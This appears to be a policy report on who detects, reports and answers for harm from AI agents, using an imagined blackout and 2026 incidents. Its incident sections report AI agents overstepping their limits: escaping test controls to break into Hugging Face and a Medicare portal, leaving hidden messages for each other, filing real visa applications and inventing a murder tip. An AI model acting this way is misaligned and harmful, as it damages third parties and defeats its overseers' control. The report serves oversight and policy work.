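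The law was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress has extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. By 23 November it had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Experts who spoke to GAO for a recent report on AI and cybersecurity want a long-term renewal, which Congress had not passed as of 23 November.

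The House has passed a renewal of the law until 2035 as section 1706 of its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations, including groups representing banks, energy companies and water utilities, asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that section. The Senate had not yet begun debating its own version of the bill. A July vote to start debate received 50 votes to 46, but needed 60, and it failed for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. Separately, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

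An argument about other matters is a poor reason to let the statute lapse. Sending a warning would still be legal, but a company's lawyers would have to judge each case without the statute's protection, and they might well take a day over a message that engineers could have sent in a minute.

It is also unclear how well the law fits control incidents. The law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", a term that suits a criminal's internet address or a piece of malicious software. The power company's record of the stolen password might qualify, but it is less clear that a transcript of the agent's reasoning would. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI and update the procedures for sharing, so Congress could use it to settle which records qualify.

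### Who leads once the harm spreads

A 2016 directive from President Obama sets out who does what after a major cyberattack in the United States, and no later president appears to have replaced it. The affected company looks after its own systems and customers. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, helps the company repair the damage and works out who else is at risk. The FBI investigates the attacker, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the intelligence agencies know. For a serious attack, these agencies and the one responsible for the affected sector form a temporary group to coordinate their work.

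Under the directive, the Department of Energy would handle the power supply in the blackout, and CISA would handle the computers. The FBI's role would be less clear because there may be no suspect. It would probably start by looking for a hacker, and the agencies could spend the first day on the wrong theory. The directive also predates frontier AI, so it gives no role to CAISSI, the government centre that knows most about how these models behave. Clayton might make up for this because he is both Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, but only while one person holds both posts.

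CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) sets thresholds for when civilian federal agencies must report to CISA and coordinate their response. No equivalent procedure binds a private utility and the developer of its AI agent.

CISA may not hear about the blackout quickly. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Utilities must separately report some disturbances to the Department of Energy. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the rule that puts it into effect was still under White House review on 11 November.

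Two days earlier, CISA had improved the form companies use to report incidents voluntarily. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) notes that CISA now asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these obviously describes a company's own software agent exceeding its instructions. Adding a separate option for AI agents would be easy and would let CISA count such cases.

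Ordering a shutdown is harder than reporting an incident. The companies involved can each stop their own part, but Congress has not passed a statute that lets an official switch off an AI model because it is dangerous. In June the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls, on weak legal grounds. The Secretary of Energy has a stronger power over the grid, and can order utilities to take emergency measures once the president declares a "grid security emergency". But the statute covers malicious electronic acts, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, so a blackout that an AI agent caused without human malice might not qualify.

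Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would require broader reporting. Essential services would have to report incidents that could have had a significant effect as well as those that did, which would cover many near misses. They would have to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and send them a full report within 72. Data centres and certain digital suppliers would also have to tell customers who were likely to be affected. If national security were at risk, a minister could direct a regulated organisation to take specific steps, such as isolating a system. These duties would apply to the two utilities in the blackout and some of their suppliers, but would not cover an AI developer merely because it had trained the model.

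Officials have rehearsed very little of this. In June 2024 CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government agencies and industry to talk through an imagined emergency and look for better ways to share information and work together. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that the exercise lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA used this exercise and a second one to develop the playbook it published in January 2025, but it does not appear to have published an account of which participants hesitated or where the handovers failed. Because the scenario was a cyberattack, it did not show how the same people would cope with an agent that no attacker controls. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted exercises on that kind of incident.

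### Handovers that nobody owns

The neighbour has to find the operator. In the blackout, the neighbour could at least trace the shared gateway to the power company. A victim with no such connection might see only an internet address belonging to a large cloud provider, which any of thousands of operators could be using. No public body keeps a register that links agents to the companies running them, and a victim who can't identify the operator can't use its reporting channel.

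The power company then has to tell the developer, but it might not do so unless their contract requires it. It could reasonably treat the incident as a configuration error, replace the password and take no further action. Only the developer could connect the incident with three similar ones at other utilities, and nobody is responsible for deciding when an odd event at one customer might be caused by a fault in the model.

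If the developer finds a fault, it has to warn its other customers. It may not know which of them run power networks, particularly if they use the model through a cloud provider or reseller. Frontier Model Forum companies can warn one another, and CISA can warn utilities. But neither the developer nor CISA has an agreed duty to make sure a warning gets from those companies to the utilities.

Under the October practices, the operator's own leaders decide when it is safe to restart the agent. The neighbouring utility bears part of the risk if they are wrong, but it has no right to see the test results or to object. The two utilities could fix this by agreeing in advance that neither will reconnect an agent to the shared gateway without the other's consent.

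Finally, somebody has to establish what happened. The companies that hold the evidence would each have reason to emphasise the others' mistakes. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but have no power to regulate. Until Congress creates such a board, the neighbour's customers may have to work out what happened from three companies' accounts.

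## How did the division of responsibility work in the incidents of 2026?

Most of the real incidents of 2026 were simpler than the imagined blackout in one respect, because a developer was running its own agent in its own tests. One company had trained the model, set its permissions and kept its logs, so it did not need a customer or reseller to tell it what had happened. Even so, several victims heard about the incidents only months later, and Hugging Face, the victim of the largest known attack, discovered the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried it out.

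### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did so because they inferred that the answers to the test might be there. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its customers get, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and most of the activity came from the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two as comparable in scale.

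According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines, took passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also stored material in a customer's account on another, unnamed service, and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

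Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It credited its own AI with an integral part in detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. On 16 July it published an account of the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its staff to some stolen Hugging Face passwords, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

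Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

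Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. Responders took the store offline and blocked the routes the agents had used, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents had built a message board. Agents were on the internet again within a day of the restart.

The decision of 27 June suggests that clear roles are not enough. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, people on call and a procedure for investigating alerts, and all of them worked. But the people with the authority to advise on stopping the test considered whether to stop it and got it wrong. The failure of early July looks more like a problem of roles, because some staff knew about the agents' messages but the leaders who needed to understand them did not.

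OpenAI also needed nine days to find and stop everything related to the incident, even though it had full control of its own computers. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue. It then found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. Containment would be harder still if hundreds of customers were running the model through several clouds.

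OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had carried out the attack, called their actions unintended, and conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the days when Hugging Face knew about the attack and OpenAI did not. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of these omitted events, where OpenAI's judgement was most in question.

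### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On the Medicare portal, it retrieved both public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

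Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it only in August, while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for public reports of security flaws. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but nobody formally told the government about the breach until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

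The delay was closer to 83 days than the 84 usually given. The usual count, from 18 June to 10 September, mixes two time zones. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California and London. The usual dates are accurate enough for comparison with other incidents.

The message then moved slowly through the government. Services Australia's security staff first saw it about 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They rated the incident as low impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and took the portal offline that evening. The flaw had stayed open for 89 days after the agent found it, and a criminal could have found it too. OpenAI had known about it for more than a month of that time.

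The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers, along with Australia's AI Safety Institute, learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia's security chief explained that his team had focused on verifying and fixing the problem. A ministerial adviser wanted to bring in the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The security chief had also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed, so both the agency and the company wanted to control the news. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's announcement on 23 September.

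OpenAI accepted responsibility for the delay more fully than for anything else that year. On 29 September it apologised and announced an Australian task force on preventing further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again when he opened his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Altman had declined to appear before the inquiry.

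OpenAI reported the breach itself, which counts in its favour. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had not detected it in almost three months, so OpenAI could probably have hidden it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

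### When a contractor or a government runs the test

The division of responsibility was more complicated in tests involving Irregular, a contractor that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Agents built on models from Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside companies during these tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

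Google's case was similar in scale. Its Gemini model reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The article says people consider this the first time an AI left a controlled test and entered real systems by itself, but that is doubtful because Anthropic has dated some of its own cases to April.

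Control over such tests is split much as it was in the blackout. Whoever sets up the test decides whether its machines can reach the internet, and the developer shapes the model's behaviour. If the contractor leaves the connection open by mistake, each company can blame the other. The developer might have expected a closed network, while the contractor might have expected the model to stop once it noticed that its targets were real.

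Neither expectation is a good reason to wait before telling the victim. Anthropic could search its own transcripts of these evaluations, and it started there when it began a wider review in July. It was therefore better placed than the developer in the blackout, who depends on a customer to report that something went wrong. A contract between a developer and a contractor should at least specify who reads the transcripts after each test and how soon, because otherwise each may assume the other is doing it.

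The UK's AISI was itself the operator in test runs from 25 to 28 July. The runs began only four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped from a test, when every evaluator had good reason to check its own systems. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

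The usual division of responsibility does not fit a government operator well. Laws such as California's put the duty to report on developers, and AISI does not develop frontier models. Developers also treat AISI as an authority to which they might report a worrying discovery. When one of AISI's own tests goes wrong, AISI needs to tell the developer and anyone affected, and explain what happened to someone outside AISI. The obvious choice would be another part of government, preferably one that does not depend on AISI for technical advice.

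### Visa applications and an invented murder tip

The least harmful incidents took the longest to reach the authorities. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications on a live US State Department website. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports, citing a State Department official, that the model filed 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Anthropic told the department on 8 October 2026. The department had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems.

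HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* instead dates all 20 applications to 2026, one in May and the other 19 in August. PJ Media is an opinion outlet, but it attributes its dates to a State Department official. HuffPost Greece credits Anthropic's website and the Washington Post without making clear which gave the dates, so PJ Media's version is somewhat more likely to be right. The difference matters because most of the applications went unreported for over 13 months on PJ Media's dates, but for between five and ten weeks on HuffPost Greece's.

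Anthropic found most of these cases in the transcript review it began in July. The review first covered cybersecurity tests, then tests in which the model was allowed to use the internet but took unintended actions on real websites. In one case Anthropic described, a model could not use a practice version of a government form, so it found and submitted the real one.

In another case, on 18 July, a model came across a website asking for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model invented a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. The website's spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

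Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the incidents were. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and suggested that the model that wrote the tip had only been producing example content. The Super Intelligence Force called the incidents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. "Fraudulent" seems too strong for a model that apparently had no plan to deceive anyone, but Anthropic's description is a little too reassuring, since a spam filter kept the false tip from the detectives and the company had no part in that.

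### How long each step took

The table counts days from the event. For Hugging Face it counts from 11 July, when the agents first got confidential information out of the company's servers.

| Incident | Operator | Operator detected it | Victim told | Government told | First published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 9 days, but the victim already knew of the attack | Unknown | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
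| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | 55 days at most | 84 days | 84 days to the agency, 93 to the prime minister's office | 97 days |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic and a contractor | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Three companies, May | Google and a contractor | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside companies, date unknown | Meta and a contractor | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
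| AISI test runs, 25 to 28 July | AISI | Unknown | Unknown | AISI is part of government; notice to others unknown | Unknown |
| 19 visa applications, August 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown, probably 10 months or more | 13 to 14 months | The victim was a government department | 13 to 14 months |
| One visa application, May 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | 4 to 5 months | The victim was a government department | 4 to 5 months |
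| False murder tip, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | 81 days | The victim was a police force | 84 days at most |

In the two cases with complete dates and no public alarm from the victim, detection took up most of the delay, at 55 of the 84 days in the Medicare case and 72 of the 81 in Philadelphia. After detection, Anthropic took nine days to tell the police about a message that had done no damage, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about a flaw that anybody could still exploit.

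The Hugging Face case is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would have warned a victim that suspected nothing. OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face the same day, which looks like a success by comparison, but Hugging Face had published its own account four days earlier. By the time of the notice, OpenAI had little to gain from keeping quiet, and Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen passwords.

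### Whether a legal deadline would have shortened the 84 days

When the agent entered the Medicare portal, no Australian law required OpenAI to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Foreign laws on frontier AI do set deadlines. The table applies them to this breach, assuming that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the latest possible date.

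| Rule | Whether it covered the case | Start of the clock | Report due | Days after access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the harm was far from catastrophic | Discovery, 12 August | 27 August | 70 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Doubtful, because the model was unreleased and the harm was slight and outside the EU | Awareness of the model's involvement, 12 August | 14 to 27 August, depending on the type of incident | 57 to 70 |
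| New York, RAISE Act | No, because it takes effect in 2027 | When the company determines that an incident occurred, 12 August at the earliest | 15 August or later | 58 or more |
| Imaginary law with 72 hours from the event | Not applicable | 18 June | 21 June | 3 |

If the Californian or European rules had applied, OpenAI would have had to report two to four weeks sooner than it did. But the report would have gone to an emergency agency in California or to the AI Office in Brussels. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, would have benefited only if the recipient had passed the warning on.

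New York's rule might have achieved nothing. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That explanation sounded weak before a parliamentary committee, but it would have been a reasonable legal defence in New York, because a company still trying to understand the facts could argue that it had not yet determined that an incident had occurred.

Reporting deadlines for victims would have started even later. Britain's bill gives essential services 24 hours to notify their regulator. Under a similar rule, Services Australia could not have reported before 11 September, when its staff first saw the email.

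If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, when its security team wrote it up, a notification deadline running from discovery could have brought its 10 September notice to Services Australia forward by at most 29 days. Even same-day notice would have come 55 days after the intrusion. OpenAI may have noticed the breach some days before the write-up, in which case the deadline could have saved slightly more time. Such a law would need to require companies to record when they first saw the evidence, because otherwise they could choose the discovery date themselves.

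If the 72-hour reporting deadline ran from the event itself, OpenAI would have missed it on 21 June without knowing that anything had happened. Such a rule would in effect require developers to monitor agents closely enough to catch incidents within three days. If that is the aim, it would be fairer to state the monitoring duty directly and separate it from the duty to report. For example, a law could give developers seven days to check the logs of any agent that had internet access, and another three to report what they found. Services Australia would then have heard by 28 June, ten days after the intrusion.

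Developers would object to the high cost. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. But much of that expense comes from searching a backlog. Checking each run as it happens would spread the work out, and OpenAI now says it does this for models in training.

A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident also gives an advantage to companies that don't look. Anthropic found the visa applications because it chose to widen its search to minor cases. Under such a deadline, a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Australia now plans a mandatory reporting law. The review that recommended it called for "time-bound" reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government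 has not decided how long companies will have, though this will matter less than when the deadline starts.

### What a clearer list of roles would have fixed

The companies and their critics have offered four explanations for these failures: mistakes in setting up tests, uncertainty about whom to call, slow detection, and reluctance to disclose. A list of roles would help with some of them much more than others.

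Uncertainty about whom to call is the easiest problem to fix. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They emailed a public inbox, and Services Australia then had to work out who else in the government needed to know. An assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. One named contact for AI incidents, with a duty to inform the relevant ministers and agencies the same day, could have removed most of the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office learning of the breach.

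It would have done much less about the rest of the delay. Of the 93 days between the intrusion and the prime minister's office hearing about it, 55 passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, another 29 before it sent the email, and the last nine inside the government. Confusion about the recipient explains where the email went, but it hardly explains why sending it took four weeks, since finding an address doesn't take that long.

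Mistakes in setting up tests are partly due to how responsibility is divided. If a contractor and a developer had to name the person who confirms, before each test, that its machines cannot reach the internet, they would probably catch some open connections. But a person doing this check before the Hugging Face attack would have believed the network was closed, because OpenAI had set up controls to keep the agents off the internet and nobody knew about the flaws the agents used to get past them.

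How quickly a company detects an incident depends mainly on whether it monitors for one, and with what tools. It needs to give someone the job, along with software that can read millions of transcripts and the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's on-call staff were responsible for monitoring on 27 June and did not see the danger. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so a test on the same attack overstates how well the monitoring works.

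Reluctance is the hardest explanation to judge because it looks like caution from outside. The 29 days fit both Kwon's account, that OpenAI wanted more facts first, and a wish to delay an embarrassing announcement. The strongest evidence of reluctance comes from another incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. The employees may have had an incomplete picture, but a lack of contact details does not easily explain OpenAI's silence.

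A list of roles could not overcome a company's reluctance to disclose an incident, and might make that reluctance easier to hide if one executive alone decided when to disclose. A firm duty to notify, backed by a penalty, would help more. Separate deadlines for notifying the victim and informing the public would also help, since a company can warn an affected agency about a flaw on the first day and still take time to establish the facts before telling the public.

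### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most important change is to how on-call staff decide whether to pause an activity, the decision that went wrong in June. That month, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. On-call staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

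OpenAI also planned to decide who has the authority to pause a test, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, which amounts to an admission that these roles had been unclear. At the time of its August report, it was still developing the list of behaviours that would trigger an escalation and building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It had already blocked the agents from the software store through which they escaped and tightened their internet access.

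OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems in the hacking test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public product's instructions and software. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it does not show that the public product is safe. But it suggests that developers who test a model without its usual safeguards run a much more dangerous agent than any of their customers do, and should guard it accordingly.

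After the Medicare incident, OpenAI changed how it notifies victims. Kwon promised that the company would tell affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and then keep them updated. It extended its search of past tests back to November 2025 and by October had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. According to press reports that an Australian official quoted in September, it also gave itself six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Its response to a later incident was encouraging. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system around the end of September, an alarm went off and OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. However, this is a single case, and it happened while the company was under close scrutiny in Australia.

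Anthropic's main change, a simpler one, was to cut off live internet access in October for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already cut off access for its cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. It is also changing how it trains its models. By October it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases like OpenAI's there. Cutting the connection should prevent another visa application or false tip from a test, as long as the isolation holds. But Anthropic will also learn less about how its agents behave on real websites before its customers send them there.

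## Who answers for the harm afterwards?

The incidents of 2026 have led to lawsuits, subpoenas and parliamentary hearings, but no court appears to have ordered a developer to pay for what its agents did. There are six main ways to make somebody answer for harm, and each requires different proof against different parties. The table applies them to the blackout, in which the power company's agent cut off 30,000 of the neighbouring utility's customers.

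| Route | Against whom | What somebody must prove | What the neighbour's customers could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Anyone who owed the victim a duty of care | The duty, careless conduct, harm, and a causal link | Compensation, if a court finds that the power company or the developer owed them a duty |
| Product liability | The maker of a product or of a component | A defect, harm, and a causal link, but usually not carelessness | Compensation for injuries and some damaged property |
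| Contract | The other party to the contract | A broken term and a resulting loss | Nothing from the power company or the developer, because they have no contract with either |
| Regulator's penalty | A company that the regulator oversees | A breach of a rule that the regulator enforces | Usually no money, since fines go to the state |
| Criminal prosecution | A person or a company | Every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent, knowledge or recklessness | Sometimes compensation, if the court orders it |
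| Public inquiry | Anyone the inquiry can summon, including officials | Nothing in advance, because the inquiry gathers the facts | An explanation |

Contracts matter mostly between the companies. If the power company paid $10 million to victims, it might try to recover part of that from the developer. But suppliers often cap what they owe. If the contract limited damages to one year's fees of $200,000, the power company would bear almost the whole loss even if the model largely caused the harm.

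### Whether anyone owes a stranger a duty of care

A negligence claim by the neighbour's customers could fail before a court considered the agent. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on a dark staircase in his building during the 1977 New York blackout and sued the electricity company, Con Edison. A jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent, but New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim in 1985. His landlord held the contract for electricity in that part of the building, and the judges wanted to keep the company's liability manageable. The neighbour's customers have a weaker connection to the power company than Strauss had to Con Edison.

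American courts are generally reluctant to make a defendant compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as a night's lost business. Courts in other countries may be more generous, especially to people who were injured.

### How a voluntary standard can count in court

If a court accepts that there was a duty, it must decide whether the company took reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States at this stage of a case. Courts often consider an industry's customs and standards, but following common practice does not protect a company if the practice itself was unreasonable. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did not have one either, but a receiver cost little compared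 with the lost cargo.

The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this reasoning as a formula. A company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose moving the gateway password to a secure store would cost $20,000 a year, and leaving it exposed creates a 1% chance each year of $5 million in damage. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the company should have moved the password. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and nobody has reliable probabilities for AI agents.

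A published standard makes the argument easier because it shows that people in the industry knew about the precaution and considered it practical. In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices that advise operators to give agents only the access they need. The customers' lawyer could show a jury that advice and ask why the agent could reach the password. A voluntary standard is evidence but does not settle the case, so the power company could respond that the advice did not suit its network.

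A stated role can also help establish the duty itself. In many American states, a company that takes on a task needed to protect third parties may owe those parties reasonable care in doing it. If the power company had agreed in writing to watch the shared gateway for both utilities, the neighbour's customers would have a better claim than Strauss had.

Public promises carry a similar risk for developers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that signatories of the accord agreed to controls that prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. If a signatory's model broke into a system, a claimant could quote that commitment even though the accord is voluntary. This possibility gives the commitment some force, but it is also a reason for company lawyers to keep future commitments vague.

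### Product liability and the new EU directive

A product liability claim usually does not require proof of carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, a decision that does not bind other courts.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI that customers use through the cloud. It covers products that enter the market or come into service after 9 December 2026. Older products generally stay under the 1985 directive.

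The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, and it is much better placed than the claimant to explain its own model.

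In the blackout, the power company built the agent for its own use, so it would probably count as the agent's maker and the developer as the maker of a component. If both are liable, a victim can collect the full amount from either.

The directive still leaves several gaps when an agent harms a third party:

- Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that is not purely for business, or the loss of private data. A family could claim for its spoiled food, but a baker could not claim for ruined dough, and the neighbouring utility could not claim at all.
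- A maker is not liable for a product that it has not put on the market or into service. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the directive would probably not have covered them even if the victims had been European households.
- A deployer that buys a finished agent and gives it too many permissions is generally not its maker. If the agent itself is safe enough, the victim has to rely on national negligence law.
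- A maker can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. Developers could try to use it whenever an agent's behaviour surprises them.

A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to make negligence claims easier, but the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025.

### The problem of many hands

Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's support for legal liability to lead to conflicts over who pays. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a more general version of this difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result, and each can blame another.

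Thompson thought each official should answer for their own contribution to the harm, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that may punish someone who neither knew nor could have known. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that excuses each person in it.

Suppose the power company had hired a contractor to install its agent. The developer knew and had documented that its model sometimes ignored written limits. The contractor left the gateway password in a file that the agent could read. The power company skipped the final test. Afterwards, the developer truthfully says that it warned its customers, the contractor that it followed the specification, and the power company that it relied on specialists.

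The blackout would not have happened if any one of the three safeguards had worked, so under the usual legal test each failure caused it. Fault is harder to establish, because each company can say it reasonably expected the others' safeguards to work. If each safeguard fails independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If each company instead relies on the other two and lets its own safeguard fail half the time, all three fail one time in eight, which makes a blackout 125 times as likely. Following Thompson, one could ask each company what it did to check that the others had done their part. The power company would have the weakest answer because it skipped the test.

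Joint liability lets victims collect all their damages from any one liable company, which can then recover the others' shares. Suppose the damage is $10 million and a court attributes 50% of the fault to the contractor, 30% to the power company and 20% to the developer. If the contractor is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the victims lose $5 million. Under joint liability, the developer could have to pay all $10 million and recover what it can from the power company. Many American states have restricted joint liability because they consider this unfair to a defendant with a small share of the fault. It is less unfair than leaving the loss with victims who had no part in causing it. Even under joint liability, victims must still prove their case against at least one company.

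### A single party that pays first

Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a "responsible party" must pay for the clean-up and damage from an oil spill, whether or not anyone proves it was careless. This party is generally the owner or operator of a leaking ship, or the leaseholder of an offshore well. There are a few exceptions, such as acts of war, and a responsible party that has paid may seek money from others who contributed to the spill. If it does not settle a claim within 90 days, the victim can turn to a federal fund. The owners or operators of most larger ships must show in advance that they could pay.

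After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP began paying claims within weeks, and many victims did not have to wait while the companies spent years arguing. A federal judge divided the fault only in 2014, attributing 67% to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to the cement contractor, Halliburton.

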